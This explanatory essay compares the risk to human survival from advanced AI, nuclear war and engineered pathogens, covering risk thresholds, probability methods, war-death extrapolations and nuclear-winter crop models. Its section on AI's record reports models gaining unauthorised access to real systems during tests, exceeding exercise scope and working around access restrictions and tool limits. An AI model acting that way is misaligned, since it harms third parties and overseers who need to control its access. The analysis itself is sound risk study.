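# Human survival with and without advanced AI: how the risk from AI compares with that from weapons and engineered diseases

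## What is being compared: the threats, the thresholds and the two questions

Researchers who study threats to human survival work mostly on human-made dangers, such as nuclear weapons, engineered diseases and artificial intelligence. They disagree about which is worst. Many say AI, others say nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, and some think humanity would do worse without advanced AI (systems that match or exceed people at most intellectual work).

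That last view addresses a different question from the others. Ranking technologies by how much they threaten human survival doesn't settle whether humanity is more likely to survive with advanced AI or without it. That requires comparing two whole futures.

Knowing which threat is largest doesn't settle whether humanity would be safer with or without advanced AI, because that also depends on how much AI would change the other risks. Suppose someone thinks that if people build advanced AI, it has a 5% chance of killing everyone over the next century, and all other dangers together have a 1% chance, because AI has brought faster vaccines and better warning of attacks. If nobody builds it, the same person gives engineered pathogens a 4% chance, nuclear war 2%, and weapons not yet invented another 2%. AI is the largest single threat on this list, but the total risk is about 8% without AI and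 6% with it. Someone else could consistently rank nuclear war first, at 3% with or without AI, add 1% for AI itself, and conclude that humanity would be safer without it.

### The threats

Nuclear weapons are the easiest of the threats to count. SIPRI, a Stockholm institute that tracks armaments, estimates in *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) that nine states held 12,187 warheads in January 2026. About 9,745 of those were in military stockpiles for potential use, and between 2,100 and 2,200 were on ballistic missiles at high alert, nearly all of them Russian or American. The total has tended to fall since the cold war because Russia and the United States dismantled retired warheads faster than states deployed new ones, but SIPRI expects that trend to reverse. New START, the treaty that limited the two countries' strategic forces, expired in February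 2026. In *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk from February 2024, the philosopher Toby Ord said there was no known scientific pathway by which all-out war with the arsenals of the time would kill everyone, though he expected those arsenals to grow.

An engineered pathogen is a disease-causing organism that people have deliberately altered or built. Nobody can count how many exist. Ord worries that one could cause a disaster through either an accident or an attack. Some scientists make pathogens deadlier or more contagious in order to study them, and pathogens escape from laboratories more often than most people realise. The risk of an attack grows because people with less skill and simpler equipment can soon use each new technique in biology. Very few people want to start a catastrophic pandemic, but the more people who are able to, the more likely it is that one of them would. Biologists have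 also described organisms that do not exist yet, especially mirror bacteria, which would be built from mirror-image molecules and which immune systems might fail to recognise.

Other weapons might come later, and nanotechnology is the usual example. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, a forum post about Ord's 2020 book *The Precipice*, notes that Ord put nanotechnology in a category of "other" human-made risks, along with such things as radical scientific experiments, and kept a separate category for unforeseen risks. Evidence about unforeseen weapons is hard to find. Leaving this group out for that reason does little harm to the ranking, but it could matter a great deal for the comparison of futures, since a world that gives up advanced AI would presumably go on inventing other things.

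AI could threaten survival through loss of control. In the most worrying form, AI systems pursue aims of their own and people can no longer correct or stop them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says this would require systems able to undermine human control, a tendency to use that ability, and people who deploy them where they have the opportunity. The more than 100 experts who worked on the report judged, from evidence published before December 2025, that current systems lacked the necessary capabilities. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), published in August, draws on newer work but reports only that AI systems have used limited control-undermining abilities in certain scenarios. This is evidence about the components of loss of control, not about the whole scenario.

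Definitions of "loss of control" vary. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) applies the term whenever developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system. This threshold is low enough that a merely erratic system would meet it, though the paper reviews evidence only on power-seeking AI. The *Singapore Consensus* also includes cases in which people passively cede control, without any rebellion by the machines. A forecast of "loss of control" is therefore hard to interpret unless the forecaster says which of these cases it covers.

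People could also do the harm themselves using AI as a tool, which is called misuse. Researchers measure it by uplift, or how much more a person can do with AI help than without it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons.

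Misuse of AI makes it impossible to rank these threats cleanly, because they overlap. If a terrorist group builds a pathogen with AI help and it kills a billion people, the deaths could be counted under AI or under engineered diseases. Ord discusses that case under pandemics, but participants in a 2022 forecasting tournament on threats to humanity listed bioweapons and nuclear weapons among the ways AI might cause a catastrophe. Rose Hadshar describes the tournament in a post written with its organisers, the Forecasting Research Institute. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* separates five kinds of AI catastrophe, from a system that seizes power to one that destabilises nuclear strategy as a side effect of its normal work. Its writer could not tell which of the five Ord's figure for "unaligned AI" included.

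It is even harder to assign a catastrophe to a single cause when AI does its damage gradually. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts the familiar scenario of a sudden AI takeover with an "accumulative" one, in which many smaller AI-driven disruptions weaken institutions, markets and public trust until some event triggers an irreversible collapse. If that event were a war, most people would probably blame the collapse on the war rather than on AI.

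### How the comparison reached the public

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, which said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority alongside other societal ...". The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern AI, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, but no leaders from Meta. Some people who work on the older threats also signed, including Alan Robock, a climate scientist who studies nuclear winter (the cooling that smoke from burning cities might cause), and Angela Kane, a former UN High Representative for Disarmament Affairs.

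The sentence does not rank the risks or estimate their probability. Someone could sign it while believing AI is ten times as dangerous as nuclear war, or a tenth as dangerous, as long as they thought both deserved the world's attention. The headlines, however, compared the sizes of the risks. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) described a risk "on Scale with Nuclear War", and Engadget's *AI presents 'risk of extinction' on par with nuclear war* went slightly further. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) stayed closer to the text and noted that the preamble was more than twice as long as the statement. In that preamble, the Center explained that people found it difficult to voice concerns about the most severe risks, and that it wanted to make it common knowledge how many experts shared those concerns. The list of names is good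 evidence that eminent people took the danger seriously in 2023, but it is no evidence of how large the danger is compared with the others.

Public worry about AI has persisted since 2023, when the press release cited a poll in which 61% of Americans believed that AI threatened humanity's future. In September 2026, after a warning from the AI company Anthropic, *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) reported growing interest in "p(doom)", slang for a person's own estimate of the probability that AI ends in catastrophe. A week later, *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (The Express Tribune, 2026) reported a poll in which about two-thirds of respondents warned of a moderate risk. These polls measure how many people worry about AI, but again they don't compare AI with other threats.

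### Three thresholds

Extinction means the death of all humans, though the 2022 tournament also counted any fall in the world's population to below 5,000. Both thresholds are very high, and Vermeer argues in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, an opinion article from May 2025, that even AI could not easily reach them.

An existential catastrophe is extinction or any other event that permanently destroys humanity's long-term potential. This definition follows Ord and includes a collapse from which civilisation never recovers and a dystopia from which it never escapes. Kasirzadeh points out that an earlier definition, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, concerns "Earth-originating intelligent life" instead of humanity. The difference has no practical importance for nuclear war, but it might for AI. If a flourishing machine civilisation replaced people, that would certainly be an existential catastrophe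 under Ord's definition, but arguably not under Bostrom's.

A global catastrophe is an event that kills more than 10% of living people within five years, although some studies use a different threshold. With about eight billion people alive, that means more than 800 million deaths. By Ord's figure, Covid may have killed more than 25 million people, or about 0.3% of humanity.

The ranking of the threats can reverse when the threshold changes. The participants in the 2022 tournament included superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate short-term forecasts, usually on geopolitical questions. Hadshar gives their median forecasts for the period to 2100. They put the risk of a global catastrophe at 4% from nuclear weapons and 2.13% from AI, nearly twice as high for nuclear weapons. They put the risk of extinction at 0.38% from AI and 0.074% from nuclear weapons, about five times as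 high for AI.

There's nothing inconsistent in this. Leaving aside extinctions too slow to meet the five-year test, the chance of extinction is the product of two other chances:

$$P(\text{extinction}) = P(\text{catastrophe}) \times P(\text{extinction given catastrophe})$$

Dividing the superforecasters' extinction figures by their catastrophe figures gives about 1 in 54 for nuclear weapons and about 1 in 6 for AI. (These are ratios of medians, so they may not match any individual forecaster's view.) As a group, the superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe was more likely than an AI catastrophe, but much less likely to end in extinction if it happened. The tournament also included domain experts, whom the organisers chose for their knowledge of a subject such as AI, biology or nuclear policy. The AI specialists among them gave AI higher figures than the superforecasters did at both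 thresholds.

Moving from extinction to existential catastrophe probably moves AI up the ranking again, because a permanent AI dictatorship would count even if nobody died. Ord's figures of 1 in 10 for unaligned AI and 1 in 1,000 for nuclear war use this wider definition and cover the hundred years from 2020, so they aren't directly comparable with the superforecasters' numbers for 2100.

### From one year to a century

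Some researchers state risk per year and others per century. If the chance of catastrophe in any one year is $p$, the chance of getting through that year is $1-p$. The chance of getting through $n$ years in a row is $(1-p)^n$, and the chance of at least one catastrophe along the way is whatever remains:

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

A yearly risk of 0.1% gives a risk of $1-0.999^{100}$, or about 9.5%, over a century. Adding up 0.1% for each of the hundred years would give 10%, which is slightly too high because each year's risk applies only if no catastrophe has already happened.

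The formula assumes that the yearly risk never changes and that each year is independent of the last. Neither assumption is quite true, because arsenals grow and shrink, a tense year often follows another, and a narrow escape can frighten governments into reform. The error may be tolerable over a century, but it becomes very large over much longer periods. At a constant 0.1% a year, humanity's chance of lasting another 10,000 years is about 1 in 22,000. If there is even a modest chance that people will one day push the yearly risk close to zero, humanity's chance of lasting that long is far higher.

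The formula suits what modellers call background risk, the yearly chance of catastrophe from every source except advanced AI. It does not suit transition risk, the chance that the arrival of superhuman AI ends in catastrophe, because people would face that risk only once.

### What kind of number a probability is

An insurer can measure the chance of a house fire by counting houses and fires, and anyone with the same records can check the result. Nobody can measure the chance of human extinction this way, because it has never happened. For a few natural dangers, such as asteroid impacts, scientists have relevant records and fairly well-established models, but they have much less of either for AI.

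The remaining kind is personal probability, also called subjective probability, which is a number expressing how strongly someone believes something will happen, given what they know. The forecasts in the 2022 tournament were of this kind. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the journal version of the tournament's results, reports that specialists and superforecasters argued for four months without either side materially changing the other's view. A tenfold gap between two measurements of the same frequency would suggest a measurement error, but two people whose personal probabilities differ that much may both have reasoned carefully from different starting points.

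Kasirzadeh separates four common uses of the word "risk": an unwanted event, the cause of one, its probability, and its probability multiplied by the harm it would do. The last two can lead to different rankings from the same beliefs. Someone who thinks nuclear war is more likely than an AI catastrophe, but expects the AI catastrophe to be much worse, would call nuclear war the greater risk by probability but could call AI the greater risk by probability multiplied by harm.

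Personal probabilities can be checked to some extent. A forecaster is well calibrated if, for example, about one in ten of the events they give a 10% chance happen, and anybody can check that with enough forecasts. A reader commenting on *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* explained that this check is hard to apply to Ord's list because it has too few events, most of them are very unlikely on Ord's own view, and they lie too far in the future. The best available substitute is to test the forecaster on other events and hope that the skill carries over. Superforecasters have passed such tests, mostly on geopolitical and economic questions with short horizons. Hadshar concedes that there is little evidence on whether their accuracy extends to AI, or to the year 2100.

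## What the historical record shows about war, disease and AI

There are no past human extinctions to count, but there are many years in which a catastrophe could have happened and didn't. A long run of such years is evidence against a very high yearly risk, because a risk that high would probably have ended the run sooner. The evidence is stronger if the run is longer and if the years ahead resemble it.

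### Eighty-one years without nuclear use

No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. A common way to turn those 81 years into a yearly probability is Laplace's rule of succession. It assumes that, before anyone looks at the record, every yearly probability between 0 and 1 is equally likely. If the event then happens in $s$ years out of $n$, the estimate for next year is

$$\frac{s+1}{n+2}$$

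With no uses in 81 years, this comes to 1/83, or about 1.2%.

The rule of three gives an upper limit on the yearly chance of use instead of a best guess. If that chance were $p$, the chance of 81 years in a row without use would be $(1-p)^{81}$, which is 5% when $p$ is about 3.6% and lower when $p$ is higher. The rule approximates this limit by dividing 3 by the number of years, and 3/81 is about 3.7%.

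These figures depend on the assumptions used, though none of them is small. Counting 1945 itself as a year of use doubles the Laplace estimate to 2.4%, and another standard starting assumption, which favours probabilities close to 0 or 1, halves it to 0.6%. A constant risk of 1.2% a year gives a 70% chance of at least one use over the next century, while Laplace's rule gives 55% because each further year without use would lower the estimate.

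These estimates cover any nuclear use, however small. A single warhead fired at a ship would end the 81-year run. For everyone to die, the first use would have to escalate into a very large exchange, which would then have to kill people everywhere, presumably more through nuclear winter than through the blasts. According to *Extinction of the human species*, a catastrophe would have to eliminate virtually everyone across all the environments people inhabit, and leave any survivors unable to sustain themselves or reproduce. There has never been a large nuclear exchange, so the 81 years give no direct evidence about how likely that is. Suppose one use in ten escalates into a large exchange and one large exchange in a thousand kills everyone. The yearly extinction risk is then about 1 in 830,000. If only one large exchange in a million kills everyone, the risk is about 1 in 830 million, and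 the record since 1945 fits both equally well. Even the probability of a large exchange is mostly a matter of judgement. Persbo (2024), in *Atomic Horizons*, gives an interim panel estimate of 0.092% a year for an exchange that kills more than 10 million people, about a thirteenth of the Laplace figure for any use at all.

Survivorship also complicates the record, since only people who survived those years can count them. This hardly matters for a limited nuclear attack, because billions of people would have lived to record it. The distortion grows with the size of the war and is total for extinction, because nobody would be left to observe a record that included one.

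The record also includes near misses. One night in 1979, four American command centres saw what looked like a massive Soviet missile attack. Officers checked the raw data from the early-warning sensors, found no missiles, and traced the alarm to a realistic simulation that had entered the live system. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) reports that President Kennedy put the chance of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 at between a third and a half. If Kennedy was right, 1962 carried as much risk as about 34 to 57 years at an annual risk of 1.2%.

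Nobody knows how much a near miss should raise the estimated risk of war. The 1979 alarm could mean that the world was minutes from disaster or that the checks worked as intended. Near misses still show that the risk varies a great deal from year to year, so an average of past years is a poor guide to a tense year in the future.

### Two hundred thousand years of survival

Humanity has a much longer record against natural dangers such as asteroids, supervolcanoes and ordinary disease. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues used it to put a ceiling on the yearly chance of extinction from all natural causes together, including any that scientists haven't discovered. They assumed a constant extinction rate $\mu$, so that the chance of surviving for $t$ years is

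$$P(T \ge t) = e^{-\mu t}$$

where $T$ is the total lifetime of the species. *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. If the yearly risk had been 1 in 14,000, the chance of lasting that long would have been about one in a million, so they treat anything higher as almost impossible. At 1 in 87,000 the chance would have been one in ten, which makes that figure a likely ceiling but not a certain one. Starting the clock with the genus *Homo*, about two million years ago, lowers the likely ceiling to 1 in 870,000 a year, or roughly 1 in 8,700 a century.

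Survivorship bias changes the ceilings by less than a factor of two if science arises in a single random step. The bias could also arise here because science may take a very long time to develop, in which case only species with long histories would ever study their own fossils, however dangerous their world was. The paper tests this by adding a second random event, the moment when a species becomes able to make scientific observations. Suppose extinction typically comes after 1,000 years and science typically takes a million. Nearly every such species dies out before developing science, and the few that develop it do so unusually early, after about 1,000 years, so they look back on a short history. Humans have a long history, which is evidence against an extinction rate that high.

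The argument fails if a species always needs a fixed time, say 195,000 years, to develop science, because then every species able to ask about its extinction risk has a long history, whatever the risk. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find this implausible. People in parts of Africa were making art and advanced tools as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia, so the timing doesn't seem to have been fixed. The upper limits on extinction risk also agree with evidence that doesn't depend on human survival. *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million years, and the fossil record contains 18 mass extinctions in 541 million years, about one every 30 million years.

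None of this puts an upper limit on the risk from new technology. The calculation covers only dangers that have stayed constant or declined over the whole period, and nobody had nuclear weapons until the last 81 years. Applying the same formula and one-in-ten standard to those 81 years rules out only extinction risks above about 2.8% a year. That limit is too high to be useful, since a risk just below it would make extinction within a century more than 90% likely, and the relevant record for advanced AI is even shorter.

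Snyder-Beattie and colleagues conclude that human-made risks are probably greater than natural ones, but this part of their argument is more speculative. They point out that if one in a thousand nuclear wars led to extinction, Kennedy's estimate of the odds of nuclear war would put the extinction risk for 1962 at more than four times their most cautious upper limit on natural risk. The one-in-a-thousand figure is an assumption that we can't test against the history of nuclear weapons.

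### Pandemics, laboratories and two weapons programmes

The same upper limit on extinction risk applies to natural pandemics, since our ancestors also faced infectious disease. Plague killed between a quarter and a half of all Europeans from 1347 to 1353. The influenza of 1918 infected more than a third of the world's population and killed more people than the First World War. Civilisation survived both. Air travel and crowded livestock have since raised the danger, while sanitation and medicine have lowered it. Modern conditions would have to have multiplied the ancient risk at least 14 times, or 870 times under the tightest limit, for a natural disease to have more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing extinction in a given year.

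The record for diseases that people store, alter or release covers only decades. Laboratories have repeatedly let dangerous pathogens out. Smallpox escaped in 1971 and 1978, and there were anthrax accidents in 1979 and 2015. These accidents killed few people by the standard of pandemics, partly because smallpox vaccines existed and anthrax rarely passes from person to person. Two pandemics may also have come from research. Many virologists suspect that the influenza pandemic of 1977 began with a laboratory accident or a vaccine trial, because the virus closely matched strains from the 1950s. The origin of Covid remains disputed. Ord said in 2024 that credible investigations were about evenly split over a laboratory leak, though one reader replied that the leak had become a minority view among people who had looked into it. If either pandemic did come from research, accidents have already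 killed far more people than biological attacks have in modern times. The count of escapes is probably too low, because laboratories don't report every one.

About fifteen countries are known to have developed biological weapons in the past century. The Soviet Union had the largest programme, which it continued in secret after joining the 1972 treaty banning such weapons. The programme employed about 9,000 scientists in a dozen laboratories and reportedly stockpiled more than 20 tons of smallpox and plague. An anthrax accident at one of its sites in 1979 killed at least 66 people in the city of Sverdlovsk. A state can evidently build an enormous capability despite a treaty. But Soviet leaders were preparing to fight a war and had no reason to want everyone dead. They never started a pandemic, probably because a contagious weapon could have spread back to their own population and because their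 enemies had nuclear weapons.

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious group, came closer to having such a motive. Its leader prophesied an apocalyptic war and came to see mass killing as a way to bring it about. The group had plenty of money and several trained scientists, and in the early 1990s it tried repeatedly to spread disease and toxins in and around Tokyo. As far as investigators could establish, those attempts killed nobody. Its members failed to produce effective material or to spread it well, and their leader tolerated little criticism. The group had more success with a chemical weapon, the nerve agent sarin. It released sarin on the Tokyo subway in March 1995, killing more than a dozen people and injuring thousands, and the police then arrested the group's leaders.

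The Soviet Union was capable of ending the world but did not wish to, and Aum, which had something close to that wish, lacked the capability. This is moderately reassuring, but it rests on a handful of cases, and the capability is getting cheaper. The first complete reading of the human genome took 13 years and more than $500 million. By 2019 a laboratory could do it in under an hour for less than $1,000. Reading a genome is much easier than making a weapon, so this comparison overstates the change, but many other techniques in biology have also become faster and cheaper.

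The small number of deaths from biological weapons so far is also weaker evidence of low risk than it seems. A few huge conflicts account for most war deaths, so someone who had seen only a few typical wars would badly underestimate the worst. Deaths from biological attacks may follow the same pattern.

### Extrapolating from war deaths

Statisticians often describe the sizes of wars with a power law. Under a power law, the chance that a war kills at least $x$ people is

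$$P(X \ge x) = \left(\frac{x_{\min}}{x}\right)^{\alpha}$$

where $x_{\min}$ is the size at which the pattern begins and $\alpha$ sets how fast the chance falls. Each tenfold increase in deaths divides the probability by the same amount, however large the war already is. The political scientist Bear Braumoeller fitted such a curve to past wars and got a chance of 3 in 10,000 that any given war would kill at least eight billion combatants, which is to say everyone. Stephen Clare, a researcher who has written about great-power war, drew on that work to estimate a chance of about 1% that a war would cause human extinction over 77 years.

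Vasco Grilo, who has worked as a contractor for a charity that plans for global food disasters, thinks this is far too high. In *Can a war cause human extinction?*, Grilo converted records of combatant deaths from 1816 to 2014 into yearly shares of the world's population, then doubled them to allow for civilians. In the worst year, combatant deaths came to 0.15% of humanity. Grilo then used a program to fit 111 types of curve to the deadliest tenth of years, and extended each curve to the point where a war kills everyone.

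| Curve fitted to the deadliest years | Yearly chance that a war kills everyone |
|---|---|
| Plain power law | 0.0122%, or about 1 in 8,200 |
| Median of the 100 best-fitting curves | About 6 in 100 trillion |
| Generalised Pareto, a related curve that here has an upper limit | Zero |
| Range among 102 curves with a very close fit | Zero to 15.7% |

Grilo preferred the median. The power law gives a risk nearly two billion times as high, although it fits past wars almost equally well. The curves diverge only for wars larger than any on record, where there are no data.

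Grilo's best-known number, a yearly risk of about 6 in a trillion that nuclear war causes extinction, is therefore not a simple power-law result. It combines the war-deaths figure with a separate model of nuclear famine. The model multiplies three probabilities:

$$0.0131 \times 0.0422 \times 10^{-6} \approx 5.5 \times 10^{-10}$$

The first, 1.31%, is the yearly chance that somebody uses a nuclear weapon in war. It comes from the forecasting site Metaculus and is close to the Laplace estimate. The second is the chance that such a war leaves the world unable to produce enough food, and the third is the chance that everybody dies if that happens. Grilo then took the geometric mean (the square root of the product) of this result and the war-deaths figure, which gives about $5.9 \times 10^{-12}$.

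The model's result depends mostly on the third probability. Grilo set it at one in a million because a typical mammal species lasts about a million years. One reader objected that this is the chance of a species dying out in an ordinary year, when the model needs the chance of its dying out during a worldwide famine. Grilo answered that famine would merely put humans in the position of an ordinary mammal. That seems hard to accept, since an ordinary mammal isn't usually living through the collapse of its food supply. Grilo also mentions that Luke Oman, a climate scientist who has modelled nuclear winter, guessed a probability between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000 for a more severe case. Using Oman's range would make the famine model's result 10 to 100 times higher, but the risk would still be very small.

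Clare raised a more general objection about model uncertainty, asking how anyone could be so confident when even a little weight on a more pessimistic model would raise the total risk enormously. For example, someone who is 99% sure that Grilo's median is right, but gives the plain power law a 1% chance, should put the yearly risk of extinction from war at about 1 in 820,000, some 19 million times the median. Grilo replied that a model's weight should depend partly on what it predicts, and that a high extinction risk fits badly with the history of war.

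This became a dispute about which average to use. One commenter said that when several plausible models disagree about the extreme cases, they should be combined using something close to the mean, which a few high values can dominate. Jaime Sevilla, whom Grilo consulted, also leaned towards the mean. Grilo kept the median, arguing that the mean ignores the lowest estimates. Grilo also pointed out as odd that, under any curve giving a yearly risk as high as the power law's, a war that had killed a tenth of humanity in a year would have at least a 14.8% chance of going on to kill everyone. Clare thought that was high, "though perhaps not ludicrously high", and allowed that the original estimate might be ten times too large. Even if it were cut tenfold, it would still be many millions of times higher than Grilo's.

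Some replies argued that such a tiny probability was itself a reason to doubt the model. Suppose a program that should print random digits prints 200 zeros. The chance of this happening by luck is 1 in $10^{200}$, so almost anyone would conclude that the program has a bug. Similarly, when a model gives odds of billions to one, most of the remaining risk probably comes from the chance that the model is wrong. Grilo accepted the principle and said that the one-in-a-million factor was meant to allow for unknowns. Another commenter suggested running the same method on 200 years of deaths from asteroids. It would give an astronomically low chance of an impact that kills a billion people, but only because two centuries is too short to see one. Grilo answered that the war data come much closer to the extreme than the asteroid data do.

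Aaron Clauset, who has studied the statistics of war for two decades, was blunter about such extrapolations, saying "these calculations are fun, but they are not science". Clauset explained that the largest events are the noisiest part of the data, and that the measure of fit Grilo used doesn't identify good models of rare extremes. Grilo conceded that the estimates could easily be wrong by many factors of ten, but pointed out that a power law can't be right for the very largest wars either, because it gives some probability to wars that kill more people than exist. *Can a conflict cause human extinction?* (Grilo, 2024) repeated the analysis with conflicts from 1400 to 2000. A power law fitted only to the 33 deadliest years of that longer record gave a yearly extinction risk of about 2 in 10 billion, so even choosing a power law doesn't settle the estimate.

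Both sides may be asking too narrow a question. One critic agreed that nuclear war was unlikely to kill everyone directly, but argued that most of the danger was indirect. A war that wrecked the leading powers might release their hidden biological weapons or leave a dictatorship in control of advanced AI. Past wars provide little evidence about either outcome.

The method also doesn't help compare war with AI. A reader of *Can a war cause human extinction?* imagined applying it to deaths caused by machines, such as cars and factory equipment, and concluding that AI, being a machine, was very unlikely to kill everyone. Grilo agreed that this would be a mistake. For AI, Grilo looked at how species die out, often after the arrival of a competitor they have had no chance to adapt to, and guessed a risk of 0.001% a year. That is about 1.7 million times the nuclear figure. Most of the difference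 comes from comparing nuclear war with past wars and AI with a new species. Anyone who thinks nuclear war differs from earlier wars as much as AI differs from cars has little reason to accept such a large difference.

### AI's short record

As of December 2026, no AI system is known to have caused a mass-casualty event on its own. AI already plays a part in killing because armed forces use it to choose targets, as Reason's *AI is already killing people—and governments are to blame* (2026) describes, but people chose to fight those wars. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms, has entries numbered up to at least 1,697, but many concern ordinary misuse. Entry 1,697, for example, is about a police officer who reportedly used a licence-plate reader to track a woman and her partners.

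Several incidents that came to light in 2026 bear more directly on loss of control, because AI models took actions that nobody had asked for or approved. In July, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), some of Anthropic's most powerful models gained unauthorised access to outside computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the testers had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a set-up mistake had left them connected to the real internet. The company had found three such incidents by July and a fourth in August. It then searched about 481 million transcripts of model activity and found no others as severe.

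The next case is harder to explain as an innocent mistake about the surroundings. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, gave Anthropic's Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network and deliberately left internet access on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the scope of the exercise in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. Anthropic's usual cybersecurity safeguards were switched off for the test.

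Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes milder behaviour in a wider range of work. Claude models had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past limits on a tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to American federal, state or local government agencies. According to Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a local police department a tip about a homicide that began "I may have information regarding this case". Anthropic judged that the real-world impact was minimal and that these cases were much less serious than the earlier break-ins.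 Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026) reports that the company also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

Marcus (2026), in *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands*, cites an Axios report of at least tens of thousands of incidents involving AI agents at OpenAI and other companies. Most are not known to have caused real-world harm. The total is hard to interpret without knowing how many tasks the agents carried out and what counted as an incident.

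The absence of a catastrophe so far is little evidence about how safe stronger AI systems will be. People have used AI chatbots on a large scale for about four years. After four years without a catastrophe, Laplace's rule gives a 1 in 6 risk of one in the next year, but nearly all of that number comes from the rule's starting assumption. Counting tasks instead of years gives a far larger sample. If none of 481 million transcripts led to a catastrophe, the rule of three puts the risk below about 6 in a billion per transcript. That limit applies only to future systems that behave like the ones in the sample. Models too weak to escape human control will have a clean record whether or not they would escape if they could, so their record is little evidence of how a system able to escape would behave.

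The incidents are better evidence about the factors that could contribute to loss of control. They show that some current models will go around a restriction to finish a task, and that developers don't always know what their models can access. They don't show models pursuing lasting aims of their own or resisting people who tried to stop them. The harm was small and the companies tightened their controls, which fairly supports some optimism. But they did so only after the models had acted, sometimes months later, and that would be too late for a system whose first serious failure was catastrophic.

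## Whether weapons or engineered diseases could kill everyone

No recorded war or disease has come close to killing everyone, so researchers also study how each weapon would kill. A catastrophe that killed 99% of people would leave 80 million alive, roughly the population of Germany. Vermeer thinks humanity could eventually recover from even a few thousand survivors, and leaving fewer than 5,000 would require killing 99.99994% of people. The last to die would be the hardest to reach, such as islanders, submarine crews and anyone who had prepared. To kill them, a weapon would have to either reach everybody or destroy something nobody can live without, and the effect would have to outlast their food stores and shelters.

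### Nuclear winter

Nuclear explosions alone would come nowhere near killing everyone. In the largest war that climate modellers usually consider, 4,400 warheads of 100 kilotons each hit cities and kill about 360 million people, or 5% of the world's population. Radioactive contamination of soil and water is worst close to the targets, and the danger to everyone else comes from smoke.

Burning cities can produce firestorms, which drive soot into the upper atmosphere, above the rain that would otherwise wash it out. Sunlight heats the soot, which makes it rise further, and winds spread it around the world. The soot blocks some sunlight, which cools the ground for about a decade and causes harvests to fail. The effects are worst in the first few years.

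In 2022 a team of climate, crop and fishery modellers, including Alan Robock, estimated how the soot would affect each country's food supply. They simulated six wars, each lasting a week, using the 2010 world population of 6.7 billion. A teragram is a million tonnes.

| Soot in the stratosphere | Warheads on cities | Killed directly | Without food by the end of year two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 teragrams | 100 of 15 kilotons | 27 million | 255 million |
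| 16 teragrams | 250 of 15 kilotons | 52 million | 926 million |
| 47 teragrams | 500 of 100 kilotons | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| 150 teragrams | 4,400 of 100 kilotons | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

The three smaller wars in the table are between India and Pakistan. The largest involves the United States, its allies, Russia and China, and it cools the world's cropland by more than 5 °C, the difference between today's climate and the last ice age. Calories from major crops then fall by about 90% within three or four years. Fish can't make up the loss, because crops normally yield 24 times as much dry matter as wild fisheries. Even the 16-teragram war would leave about 14% of humanity without food, which is enough for a global catastrophe.

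On these figures, about a billion people survive the largest war, though the true number could be higher or lower. The modellers assumed that all international trade in food stops, that livestock still eat half as much grain as they do now, and that nobody develops new sources of food. Hungry people would presumably slaughter more animals, plant hardier crops and build greenhouses. But the modellers also assumed that each country feeds as many people as it can at 1,911 kilocalories a day and gives the rest nothing. It seems unlikely that any government would impose such strict rationing in the second year of a nuclear winter. If a country with food for a quarter of its people shared it equally instead, nearly everyone there would starve.

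Most countries in the 150-teragram scenario can keep less than a quarter of their people alive. Australia does much better because wheat supplies almost half of its calories once trade stops, and its simulated wheat crop shrinks only slightly or even grows. This result is less certain than it seems, because the modellers used spring wheat to represent all wheat and expected refugees to arrive from Asia. New Zealand would also suffer less than most countries. For everyone to die, farming, fishing and food stores would have to fail for years in both countries and in every other refuge. Nothing in the six scenarios comes close to that, which is consistent with Luke Oman's very low guess.

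The amount of soot is more doubtful than the crop modelling. In simplified form, it is a product of five uncertain numbers:

$$\text{soot} = N \times A \times F \times s \times h$$

Here $N$ is the number of warheads that set cities on fire, $A$ the area each one burns, $F$ the fuel per unit of area, $s$ the share of the fuel that turns into soot, and $h$ the share of the soot that reaches the stratosphere. If $F$ and $h$ were each half as large as assumed, the soot reaching the stratosphere would fall from 150 teragrams to 37.5. That is close to the amount in another of the six scenarios, in which about 2.1 billion people run out of food instead of 5.3 billion.

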